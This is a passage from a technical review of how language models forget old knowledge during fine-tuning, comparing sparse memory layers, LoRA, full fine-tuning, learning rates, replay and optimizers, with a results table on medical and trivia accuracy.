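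Most existing models have no memory layers, and adding them afterwards has given weaker results. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced several feed-forward blocks of Qwen 2.5 0.5B with memory layers and retrained those layers on general conversations. Their KL-based rule for choosing slots preserved old knowledge less well than TF-IDF when the new facts came from TriviaQA, but it stabilized training on another set of questions.

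In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), Gupta, Shah and colleagues kept the original blocks and added memory layers beside them. They trained the model on medical exam questions and measured forgetting by its accuracy on trivia questions and its perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

| Method | Medical exam | Trivia questions | Perplexity |
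|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory replaces blocks, KL rule | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| Memory added, TF-IDF rule | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |
| Memory added, KL rule | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Memory added with adjustable strength, KL rule | 37.8% | 22.3% | 13.1 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

Except for the version that discards the original blocks, every method that learned more also lost more trivia, and Gupta and colleagues report only one learning rate for each. The results therefore don't show that sparse updates would beat LoRA or full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate. The added layers make the model about 10% larger, although each training step updates only 1.4 million parameters, compared with 9 million for LoRA and 494 million for full fine-tuning.

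### Smaller steps

The simplest change is to lower the learning rate. Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million parameters to the same error on English text, then fine-tuned each until it reached a fixed error on Spanish, so that they could compare forgetting at equal learning. Lower learning rates during fine-tuning reduced forgetting, with and without replay. Higher learning rates during pretraining also reduced forgetting, and other researchers have linked these higher rates to solutions that are less sensitive to changes in the weights.

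Once the learning rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps needed to reach the target without reducing forgetting any further.

The earlier distinction between consistent pushes and random drift may explain this. If the number of steps is inversely proportional to the learning rate η, lowering η doesn't change how far a consistent push moves the weights in total, but the distance covered by random noise shrinks in proportion to the square root of η. Smaller steps would therefore reduce the damage from noise but not the interference from learning the new material.

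Replay removes much of the need for a low learning rate. When Marek and colleagues mixed old and new text in each batch, they could train models at a high learning rate and reach the Spanish target much sooner, without the forgetting that such a rate otherwise causes. They measured elapsed time, which includes the time spent processing the replayed text.

How much a model forgets depends on the optimizer as well as the learning rate. Liu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 with either AdamW or a newer optimizer called Muon, then fine-tuned both versions with each optimizer on mathematics, instructions and code. Keeping the pretraining optimizer always gave the best tradeoff between learning and forgetting. They suggest that each optimizer leaves the model with characteristic internal activations, and that further updates from the same optimizer disrupt them less.

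In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SGD caused much more forgetting than the other optimizers for the same amount of learning, but it reduced forgetting in Lin and colleagues' sparse memory layer. The memory layer may explain the difference, since Lin and colleagues suspect that adaptive step sizes, momentum and weight decay interact badly with sparse updates. Liu and colleagues also measured forgetting in GPT-2 by its error on general text, so their ranking of optimizers may not hold for individual facts.
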